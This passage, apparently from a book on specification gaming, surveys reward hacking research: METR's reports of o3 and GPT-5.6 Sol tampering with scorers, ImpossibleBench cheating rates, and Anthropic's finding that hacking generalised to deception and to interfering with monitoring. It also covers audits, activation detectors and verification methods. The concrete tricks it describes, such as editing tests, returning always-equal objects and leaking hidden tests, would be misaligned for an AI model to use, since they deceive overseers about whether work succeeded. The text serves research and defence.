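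AlphaEvolve beat the best known result on several problems. One is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

But the researchers also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". It appeared in the first problem they tried, which asks for a function f that makes this score as large as possible:

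score = smallest overlap of f with a copy of itself shifted by t ÷ (area under f)²

where t may be anything from 0 to 1, and the overlap is the integral of f(x) × f(x + t). Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score more than 0.411. AlphaEvolve always ended up suggesting a highly irregular function that exploited the verifier's way of calculating integrals and got an impossibly high score.

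A made-up function shows how a verifier can go wrong on such a problem. Suppose f consists of 200 spikes, each of height 1 and width 0.001, spaced 0.01 apart. Its area is 0.2. If a verifier tries only shifts that are multiples of 0.01, the spikes always line up with other spikes, so the smallest overlap it finds is 0.1 and it reports a score of 0.1 ÷ 0.04 = 2.5. But at a shift of 0.005 every spike falls into a gap, so the overlap and the true score are both zero. The same verifier would be quite accurate for smooth functions, which change little between shifts. Calculating an integral from a limited number of points has the same weakness.

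Because there was a proven limit of 0.411, a false score could not be mistaken for a discovery. Many problems have no such limit, and a solution's appearance does not show whether it is valid. In a related problem, Georgiev and colleagues raised the best known value from about 0.90 to 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps that is also highly irregular, but valid. They say that if they repeated the first problem, they would allow only functions made of steps of a fixed width. The area under such a function is a simple sum, so there is much less for a search to exploit.

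### Language models that tamper with their tests

When the criterion is a network, as with the reward models of the previous chapter, it can reward features that nobody intended it to reward. Rogero recounts that OpenAI trained a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score text higher if it mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Training made such mentions more common. OpenAI then trained further models on the resulting text, which spread the habit. The company explained the cause in April 2026.

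A language model that writes and runs programs may be able to change the test it is scored on. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes cases that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found while testing OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a program for a graphics processor that would be scored on speed, provided its output matched a correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated. o3's program searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it. It also switched off the step that makes the timer wait until the processor has finished, so it seemed to take almost no time. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with its output came out true.

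METR had tried the tasks on people and on earlier models to make them hard to cheat on. It found the cases of cheating by checking suspiciously high scores and by having another language model read o3's work. Both methods missed some cases, so its counts are probably too low.

Unlike the lists of anecdotes, METR's report gives rates. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30 per cent, more than 43 times as high, and in one task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate may have been higher because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, but those tasks were also harder and used different supporting software. People paid to do the same tasks, with a bonus for high scores, almost never cheated in this way. METR knows of one instance, but people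 also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

### Rates on impossible tasks

It is often hard to tell whether a high score comes from a clever solution or a trick. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this problem by setting programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. They take an ordinary task, with a written description and a set of tests, and change the tests to contradict the description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test might require it to classify 7 as not prime. They instruct the model to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test is wrong, and not to alter the tests. If the model's program passes, the model must have departed from the description or broken the instructions.

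The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer, and in the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers to the same question. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real faults in large software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems. For SWE-bench, they discarded any altered test that the original correct solution could still pass.

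The models passed in several ways. Some edited the tests despite the instructions, some wrote a special rule for the exact case in the test, and some returned an object that compares as equal to everything. Others counted how many times the test called their function and returned a different answer the second time. Claude models passed the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mostly by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods.

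These are the rates for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time:

| Tasks | Conditions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, one-off | Strict instructions | 2.9% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 92% |
| SWE-bench, one-off | Strict instructions | 76% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions | 54% |
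| SWE-bench, conflicting | Looser instructions | 66% |
| SWE-bench, conflicting | Strict instructions and a way to hand the task back to a person | 9% |

The same model therefore cheated in between 1 and 92 per cent of tasks, depending on the tasks and the instructions. Under the loosest instructions, the model had to follow the description and also pass all the tests. It could not do both, so a model that passed the tests was at least obeying half of the request. But GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in more than 85 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks when the researchers did not tell them to pass the tests.

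The benchmark measures what happens when honest work cannot succeed, which is useful to know because test suites do contain errors. Its figures do not show how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary programming work, where most tasks have an honest solution and a model that finds it does not need to cheat.

Rogero collects several measurements of newer models, which vary just as widely. METR found attempts at reward hacking in about 80 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's runs on an early version of one set of tasks. Cursor, a company that sells programming tools, had a language model examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 and concluded that in 63 per cent of the successful runs, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working it out. The research organisation Transluce found severe cases of overstating success or weakening checks in almost 2 per cent of transcripts of real programming sessions. These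 figures use different definitions of cheating, so they can't be used to rank the models.

It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, but the newer Claude models in their study cheated less than an older one. According to Rogero, Cursor also found an increase with capability, except among OpenAI's models, while more capable models showed less reward hacking on a benchmark called SpecBench. The effect of task difficulty is uncertain too. Results from a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman suggest that models that behave well on standard tasks may start to cheat on harder ones. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on the altered versions of easy tasks than on those of harder tasks, perhaps because finding a trick in a complicated program is itself difficult.

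### A measurement that depends on the scoring of cheats

Frequent cheating can make it impossible to measure how capable a model is. One common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it from more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

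The estimate of the time horizon depends on how METR scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| METR leaves the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The longest tasks matter most to the estimate because they determine where the success rate falls to one half. If a model cheats on those tasks and the runs count as successes, the success rate hardly drops across the range of task lengths, so the estimate has to be extrapolated. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the runs as failures gives the lowest estimate, but a model that cheated on a task might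 have been able to solve it honestly.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes the model's abilities are not far beyond those of other leading models, based on other benchmark results and the general trend. OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

A month later, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data. METR's investigators concluded that the models' main motive seemed to be interest in how the test's scorer worked.

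### Blind search and knowing better

An evolutionary algorithm can produce behaviour that looks very much like deceit. Charles Ofria wanted to keep the self-copying programs he studied from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system tested the mutant in isolation and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The programs eventually got faster anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that sometimes skipped, at random, the work that speeds up copying, which gave them a fair chance of passing the test.

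Mutant programs that happened to stop during the test survived and the others did not, which could happen without any of them understanding the test. Similarly, METR points out that the network controlling the boat in CoastRunners had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represent or what people expect of a race, so it could not have known that it was doing anything wrong.

Language models are different, because they can describe what the user wants. After o3 had planned the trick with the graphics processor, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. (On some other tasks, it consistently said that its tricks were what the user wanted.) METR also added various instructions to a task and counted how often o3 planned a hack in its first response. Rogero reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these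 counts:

| Added instruction | Runs with a planned hack, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the results will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 14 |

With only 20 runs per instruction, the differences could easily be due to chance. But if missing information about the intention were the main cause, supplying it should have made a large difference, and it didn't. In ImpossibleBench, by contrast, stricter instructions reduced o3's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Clear instructions therefore sometimes help a great deal, but nobody can yet predict when they will.

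The ten "no" answers are weaker evidence than they seem. They show that o3 could classify its plan correctly when asked, but not that this judgement played any part in its planning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, after all, described a method of addition that it had not used. METR also suggests that o3 might treat such tests as a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. In other cases, researchers can't tell whether a model is being deceptive or has misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4.1 passed one impossible test by making a program prefer an outdated setting, and said this kept the program compatible with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not say whether the model had invented this as an excuse or had misread the task.

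In another experiment, to study preferences directly, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained versions of o3 to hold certain beliefs about what the user and developer wanted and what the grading program would reward. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured satisfying the grading program when this conflicted with people's instructions, and did so more as training progressed. One would expect this if training rewards whatever satisfies the grader. A designer can respond to the boat's behaviour by improving the description of the task, but this is not enough if the model already has an accurate description and training favours a high score over following it.

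### What else changes in a model that learns to hack

In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic tested whether learning one trick, such as editing tests, changes a model's other behaviour. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage AI safety research, though the criterion did not require any of these behaviours.

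To explain such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a flawed criterion may learn a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task. This strategy would apply to a human supervisor as well as to a set of tests. In their account, models progress from exploiting superficial features such as length, to inventing reasoning and exploiting a judge's biases, to tampering with tests and records. This order is plausible, but it is a hypothesis, and the cases above mostly come from finished models rather than from one model followed through training.

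One result in Anthropic's study suggests a somewhat different explanation. When the developers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, much less of the other misbehaviour appeared. The reasons are still poorly understood, but one possibility is that a model rewarded for breaking rules becomes more inclined to break rules in general, whereas a model with permission is only following instructions. If so, the harm depends partly on whether the trick counts as rule-breaking in its context.

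The developers also tried to remove the problem through further training on human judgements. Rogero reports that the misbehaviour disappeared from casual conversations but remained in more complex tasks.

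## Why testing and inspection can miss a bad solution

In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee. The network learned to reproduce his steering from camera images of the road. After a few minutes of training on each trip, he let it drive by itself. It drove well until the Humvee approached a bridge and suddenly swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) recounts that he found the cause only after testing the network's responses to many images. The network had been using the grass beside the road to judge the road's direction, which failed at the bridge.

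On a road with grassy edges, a network that follows the grass steers much the same as one that follows the road, so tests on such roads would not have revealed the fault. Pomerleau's later tests revealed it partly because he already knew that the network failed at bridges.

### What a series of passed tests establishes

If a network fails on a fraction p of all inputs, the chance that it passes N tests on randomly drawn inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is below 5 per cent when p is 3/N or more. Engineers who see no failures in N tests can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/N. After 300 tests without a failure, for example, the limit is about 1 per cent.

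*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none had gone wrong, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, would be one in 500,000 encounters, so a fleet with a million encounters a year might still have two failures in that time.

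This limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose the Humvee's network fails at every bridge, and one in 100,000 pictures from Pomerleau's usual roads shows a bridge. A test on 10,000 random pictures from those roads would include no bridge about 90 per cent of the time. The engineers would then correctly conclude that the network would fail on fewer than 3 in 10,000 such pictures. But on a route with a bridge every mile, it would fail within the first mile.

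The formula also holds only if nobody selected the network for passing those particular tests. A network that fails on 2 per cent of inputs has one chance in 430 of passing 300 random tests. But if an optimiser tries a thousand such networks, all with different faults, on the same 300 tests, there is about a 90 per cent chance that at least one will pass them all. Engineers who then apply the formula to that network will put its failure rate below 1 per cent, when it is 2 per cent. A fresh set of 300 tests would almost certainly expose the fault, as long as the optimiser never uses them.

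Testing every state is possible only for small systems. A system with n on-off settings has 2ⁿ states. At a million tests per second, trying them all takes about 13 days for 40 settings, 36 years for 50 and more than 36,000 years for 60.

### Equal scores, different networks

Engineers usually measure accuracy on held-out data, examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. The XOR networks for the two sensors were a small example. Both formulas were right on all four training inputs, but only one raised a false alarm at one half.

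D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times, changing only the seed for the random numbers used in training. They then tested all 50 networks on ordinary held-out photographs, on altered versions of these, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
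|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The networks' accuracy varied far more on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, and a network's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Even where their accuracy was almost identical, the networks made different mistakes. On average, two networks gave different answers for 16 per cent of the ordinary images and 51 per cent of the ObjectNet images.

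However, average accuracy was 56 points lower on pixelated images than on ordinary ones, a much larger gap than the differences between networks. All 50 networks shared most of that loss, so underspecification explains only a small part of it. D'Amour and colleagues also discuss failures with another cause, such as a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The training data favoured this wrong feature, so any network with the best possible score would have used it. An underspecified procedure could have returned a sound network with the same score, but selecting by score does not favour that network over a flawed one.

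The problem also affected a model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of it that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two versions were about equally good at estimating the risk of disease for each of the four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test to choose between them.

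D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every behaviour an application requires. This would have worked for the camera, because the designers knew that clinics use different cameras. It works less well for a condition nobody has thought of, as with the bridge.

### Proving that a network has no bad inputs

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to check all of the inputs instead of testing a sample. The engineers write down a property, usually that the output stays within certain limits for every input in a certain region. For the neural pump controller, the property could be that the speed never falls below 1,200 revolutions per minute for any demand and temperature in the plant's normal range. A program called a verifier then looks for a counterexample or proves that there is none.

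The tent function from the chapter on depth shows how such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½)

We can prove that t(x) never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1 by checking two cases that cover every input. When x is at most ½, the second neuron is off and the output is 2x, which is at most 1. When x is above ½, the neuron is on and the output is 2 − 2x, which is also at most 1.

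A network with n ReLU neurons may need up to 2ⁿ such cases. Katz and colleagues prove that the search for a counterexample is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is always fast. Their proof uses a kind of puzzle called 3-SAT, which consists of a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three variables, or their opposites, and requires at least one of the three to be true. A single ReLU can check one condition:

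y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If each q is 0 or 1, y is 1 when at least one q is 1, and 0 otherwise. The output layer adds up the y values, so for a puzzle with 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution. (Some extra neurons handle inputs between 0 and 1.) A verifier that was fast for every network could quickly solve every such puzzle, and therefore every other problem in NP.

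Real networks are often easier to verify than the worst case. The collision-avoidance system used 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases per network. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, splits the problem into cases only when necessary, and for many neurons it never needed to. The networks give the best advice the lowest score, and one property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a certain level whenever the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours of computing time and ran out of time on the other four.

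Newer verifiers calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits for each layer's values, and split the problem into cases where those limits are too loose. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems for networks with about 100 to 138 million parameters. The largest network is an image classifier, and some of the properties to be verified for it allow only one pixel to change. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. One set of problems uses vision transformers, which its designers kept below 80,000 parameters because such networks are hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Mistral Large 4 has more than 7,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in these tests.

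Verifiers can also be wrong. A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so a network proved to have a property may still violate it in practice when its output is very close to the limit. Verifiers may also contain programming errors, and nobody knows the right answer to most of the competition's problems in advance. The organisers therefore deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and give only 10 for a right one. They also include problems with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that report false properties as proved.

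### What a proof leaves out

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. Engineers who had not thought of the bearing might prove that the pump never exceeds its maximum speed, and the pump would still seize. If they had thought of the bearing, they could have included it in the property, but also in the optimiser's criterion.

The written property can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and slow. It could in 35 of the 36 networks they tested, but this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which may not have been "clear of conflict". Checking another property did reveal an error. For one input, a network's advice was inconsistent with the table of correct advice it was meant to replace. This confirmed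 a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Engineers can write exact properties about an aircraft's distance and speed because these are numbers, but this is much harder for language. One set of problems in the competition concerns chatbots that must admit to being machines when a user asks. A language model first turns the user's sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters then classifies the list. The verifier can prove that the small network classifies every list in some region correctly. The proof does not show that every way of asking the question produces a list in that region, because the language model determines which list each sentence becomes.

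### Searching a model for a hidden objective

When nobody can write down what to look for, auditors have to explore the model. Researchers measure how well this works by planting a behaviour in a model and asking teams to find it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises from 2025. In one, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and then to conceal it, and three of the four teams found the objective. In the other, Jordan Taylor and colleagues used models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability. Auditors who could only send the models text and read the replies could not identify them.

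A team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to investigate. They had trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing programs that pass only the given tests. They had also trained the models not to admit the behaviour. The auditor made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

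With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. These are its results with some additional tools:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, written by a second language model | 58.0% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answers must begin with, also written by a second model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automatic audit | 30.9% |
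| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools did not examine the model's internals. Tools that did so helped, on average, on models that were easy to audit, although sparse autoencoders made little difference overall on any type of model. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, the auditor did slightly worse, on average, with tools that examined internals than without them. The average success rate across all tools was 22 per cent for the type of model that was hardest to audit.

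Sometimes a tool revealed a useful clue but the auditor did not understand it. For the model that wrote programs to pass only the given tests, the sparse autoencoder listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a clue to the planted behaviour, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Features related to AI governance did help with another model, which was sceptical about laws on AI. The auditor found this behaviour in 8 of 16 runs with the autoencoder and in 1 of 16 without it. However, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with tools that didn't look inside the model.

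These results probably underestimate what a stronger auditor could do, since Haiku is a small model and often used its tools badly. In other ways the task was easier than a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour planted by a short extra round of training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually. Every model also had a planted behaviour, and the auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The auditors of a commercial model don't know whether it has a hidden objective, and a list of ten suspicions would not establish whether it does.

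### Detecting reward hacking from activations

Auditors examine a model before people use it, but its activations can also be monitored while it works. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a detector built from two versions of a model, one trained on examples of reward hacking and the other on control examples. Sparse autoencoders convert both versions' activations at every token into features, and a classifier is trained on these features to tell the versions apart. While the model writes a new answer, the classifier estimates the probability that the model is reward hacking.

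*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tracks what a model represents as training progresses. At each stage, the researchers show the model the same programming tasks with finished solutions, some honest and some not. A proxy evaluator gives the score used in training, and a better evaluator gives the true score. The researchers then measure whether the model's activations represent that a solution is correct, that it will get a high proxy score, or that it exploits a weakness. A model that represents correctness and proxy score separately has at least the information it would need to game the test, even if it has not yet done so.

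Researchers can inspect both the model and the criterion. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function and uses a sparse autoencoder to divide each answer's score into contributions from separate features. A reader could then see, for example, whether most of an answer's score came from a feature for length. The method depends on the conjecture that reward hacking comes from particular features that inflate the score without improving quality.

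A detector trained on known tricks may miss new ones. Google DeepMind's comparison gives some reason for concern, because detectors using a few autoencoder features did clearly worse on kinds of harmful messages absent from their training examples. The simple probe did not have this problem, so the weakness is in some detectors and not in activations generally.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of reward hacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest runs. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on its broad set of software tasks. In 100,000 such runs, the detector would correctly flag 693 and wrongly flag 993. On METR's research tasks, where the rate was about 30 per cent, nearly 98 per cent of the detector's alarms would be correct. A developer who wants to act on every alarm therefore needs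 to know roughly how often the model cheats, which is one of the things the detector is used to find out.

### Readable models for important decisions

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should not use opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then try to explain them. Her main reason is that a separate explanation can't always match the model, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and a defendant or a patient can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases. She recommends models that are readable from the start, such as short lists of rules or scores that a person can add up by hand.

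Rudin rejects the common objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data whose columns already have clear meanings, such as age or blood pressure. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. A few rules about age, sex and previous offences predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS does. The example is convincing for court records, but COMPAS is opaque largely because its owner keeps the formula secret, so the comparison is little evidence of what deep networks can do.

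Scientific American reports that readable methods do worse when the input is raw data. A rule about a single pixel is useless because a pixel means nothing by itself, whereas deep networks are good at extracting meaningful facts from many pixels. Andrea Vedaldi of the University of Oxford describes a network that could learn from old mammograms to recognise signs of future cancer that no doctor knows about. A model built only from the signs doctors already know would miss these. But a woman deciding whether to have surgery would have to rely on the network's warning even though nobody could explain it.

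Rudin's advice seems right for the pump controller. The controller has only two inputs, demand and temperature, so engineers could replace the network with a table of 20 demands by 20 temperatures. A mechanic could read all 400 speeds in a few minutes and cross out every one below 1,200. The pump would probably use a little more energy, but engineers would no longer need a verifier. This check still depends on finding a mechanic who knows how the bearing gets its water. It also works only for small tables. The collision-avoidance networks replaced a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for anyone to read.

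### Opaque compared with what?

Søgaard points out that the alternative to a network is often a person, and people are opaque too. He imagines a doctor, Mary, whose patients with sleep apnoea all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When a new patient with bushy eyebrows complains of poor breathing at night, she diagnoses sleep apnoea. The patient suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary can't determine whether they did by examining her own thoughts, because people's reports of their reasons are often unreliable, and she may not even remember her earlier patients' faces.

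A network is easier to investigate than a person in several ways. Its owners can print every step of a calculation, keep a complete record of its training, and show it the same patient's photograph with thinner eyebrows to see whether the diagnosis changes. They can't run that last test on Mary, because she would remember the first photograph. Søgaard concludes that networks are less opaque than people in practice, but he allows that people may still be preferable for other reasons, for instance if they cope better with unusual cases or if patients find it more dignified to see a doctor.

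His comparison is a good reply to anyone who would reject a network just because nobody can read it. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher, similarly says that people trust their brains without knowing how they work. But people have other grounds for that trust. A human driver who has only seen roads with grassy edges still knows what a bridge is and that a car must stay on it. Pomerleau's network had learned only what lowered its error on a few minutes of driving, so its good record on those roads was much weaker evidence that it could handle a bridge than the same record would be for a person.

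If Mary wrongly associates eyebrows with sleep apnoea, her colleagues probably don't, so a second opinion may correct her. But if a thousand hospitals install the same network, they all get the same error, and checking with another copy will not reveal it.

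## Limiting the search and revising the criterion

Since testing and inspection can miss a bad solution, designers also try to make the search less likely to return one. The simplest way is to keep the search close to solutions people already know.

### Staying near the examined region

Suppose the water plant has years of records at pump speeds between 1,200 and 1,600 revolutions per minute, and the engineers forbid any other speed. The optimiser then returns 1,200, which keeps about four-fifths of the saving and protects the bearing, even if nobody has thought of the bearing. The restriction also works for the neural controller, because a limiter can raise any speed below 1,200 to that minimum, whatever the network's weights are.

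Such bounds protect less well as the number of design variables grows, because each variable can stay in its usual range while the combination is new. If the past settings fill a ball and the bounds form the smallest box around it, the ball takes up 79 per cent of the box with two variables but only 0.25 per cent with ten. With ten variables, then, nearly everything the bounds permit has never been tried. Bounds are also hard to write for language, since a harmful answer can consist entirely of ordinary words.

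Early stopping ends the search before it reaches the best score. The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton suggest that there is a good place to stop, but the proxy score keeps rising past it, so designers need another measurement to find it, such as people's judgements of sample answers during training. In the earlier example with three possible answers, quality falls from 0.844 with four samples to 0.808 with ten. If each judge accepts or rejects one answer, designers need about 900 judgements at each stage for this fall to be twice its standard error. That may be practical for short answers, but not for decisions whose results take years to appear.

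Developers of language models often use a KL penalty, which makes it costly for training to move the model away from its starting point. Training then maximises:

expected reward − b × KL divergence from the starting model

The best solution is the same reweighting of answers that Gans used, with b in place of λ, so his example also shows what the penalty does. As b decreases, quality first rises, then falls because the penalty becomes too weak to keep answer C rare.

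A strong penalty can fail too. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues proved that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high expected reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence while its answers get no better. The reason is that the KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common an answer becomes. Making an extremely rare answer merely rare therefore costs very little. The table uses the power-law error from the chapter on searching harder and raises the probability of the answers with the largest errors:

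| Error exceeds | Original probability | New probability | Gain in expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | 167 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.001 | 1,667 | 0.027 |

However large b is, the gain exceeds the penalty if the table is continued far enough. In the last row, 999 answers in 1,000 are no different from before, so true quality hardly changes. If the errors are normally distributed instead, the penalty outgrows the gain as x increases. With a standard deviation of 1, giving errors above x a probability of δ gains roughly δx but adds about δx²/2 to the KL divergence.

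The proof means that a small KL divergence is no evidence that a high reward is genuine. It doesn't imply that ordinary training will fail in the way it describes, because a real reward model can't give infinite scores and a training run is unlikely to come across an answer that the model writes once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

### Sampling from the top instead of taking the maximum

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in 2016, the q-quantiliser. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the settings that experienced operators choose. It ranks these actions by the proxy, keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. Cross and colleagues mention quantilisers as a design that limits optimisation instead of relying only on training before deployment.

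The guarantee follows from the definition. If the operators choose action a with probability t(a), the quantiliser chooses it with probability t(a)/q if it is in the top fraction and 0 if it is not. (An action on the boundary falls in between.) No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost c(a) that is never negative:

expected cost ≤ sum over all actions of (t(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost under the trusted distribution

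This holds for every such cost, including one that nobody has thought of. Suppose one in 10,000 of the operators' settings ruins a bearing worth £50,000, so the average cost is £5 per decision. A quantiliser with q = 1 per cent has an expected cost of at most £500 per decision. If the ruinous setting scores best, an optimiser that takes the maximum loses £50,000 every time.

The same limit protects against heavy-tailed errors. In the last row of the table, certain answers become 10¹² times as likely, while a quantiliser with q = 1 per cent can make them at most 100 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because it can only keep an answer that appears among the n samples, and the chance that a given answer appears is at most n times its original probability.

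In the three-answer example, a quantiliser with q = 50 per cent reaches a quality of 0.88, better than best-of-n sampling with any number of samples. With q = 10 per cent, quality falls to 0.80. When q is below about 6.4 per cent, the result is worse than the model's ordinary answers, because C makes up too much of the top fraction.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If the operators cause £10,000 of damage in an average year, a limit of a hundred times that still allows an average of £1 million a year. The limit also covers only a single choice. If a system makes ten choices in a row, each with q = 10 per cent, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was among the operators. Applying the quantiliser to whole plans avoids this, but then the designers need a trusted distribution of plans.

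### Training against many possible criteria

Designers may suspect that their proxy is wrong without knowing where. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train a policy against every reward function that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy on the behaviour of a reference policy. Training maximises the policy's reward under whichever of these functions gives it the lowest reward.

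They derive a formula for that worst case. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, in standard deviations above the reference policy. The smallest possible improvement in true reward, on the same scale, is then:

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. To calculate it, we divide how often the new policy takes each action in each situation by how often the reference policy does, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the reference policy's behaviour. With r = 0.8, a policy with P = 1 and χ² = 1 is guaranteed to improve true reward by at least 0.8. A policy with the same proxy reward but a χ² of 5 could lower true reward by as much as 0.4.

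Doubt about the criterion thus turns into a penalty for leaving familiar behaviour, which is much stricter than the KL penalty. In the last row of the table above, χ² is about a billion. The formula gives no protection if the policy does things that the reference policy never does, because the correlation doesn't restrict the true reward for that behaviour.

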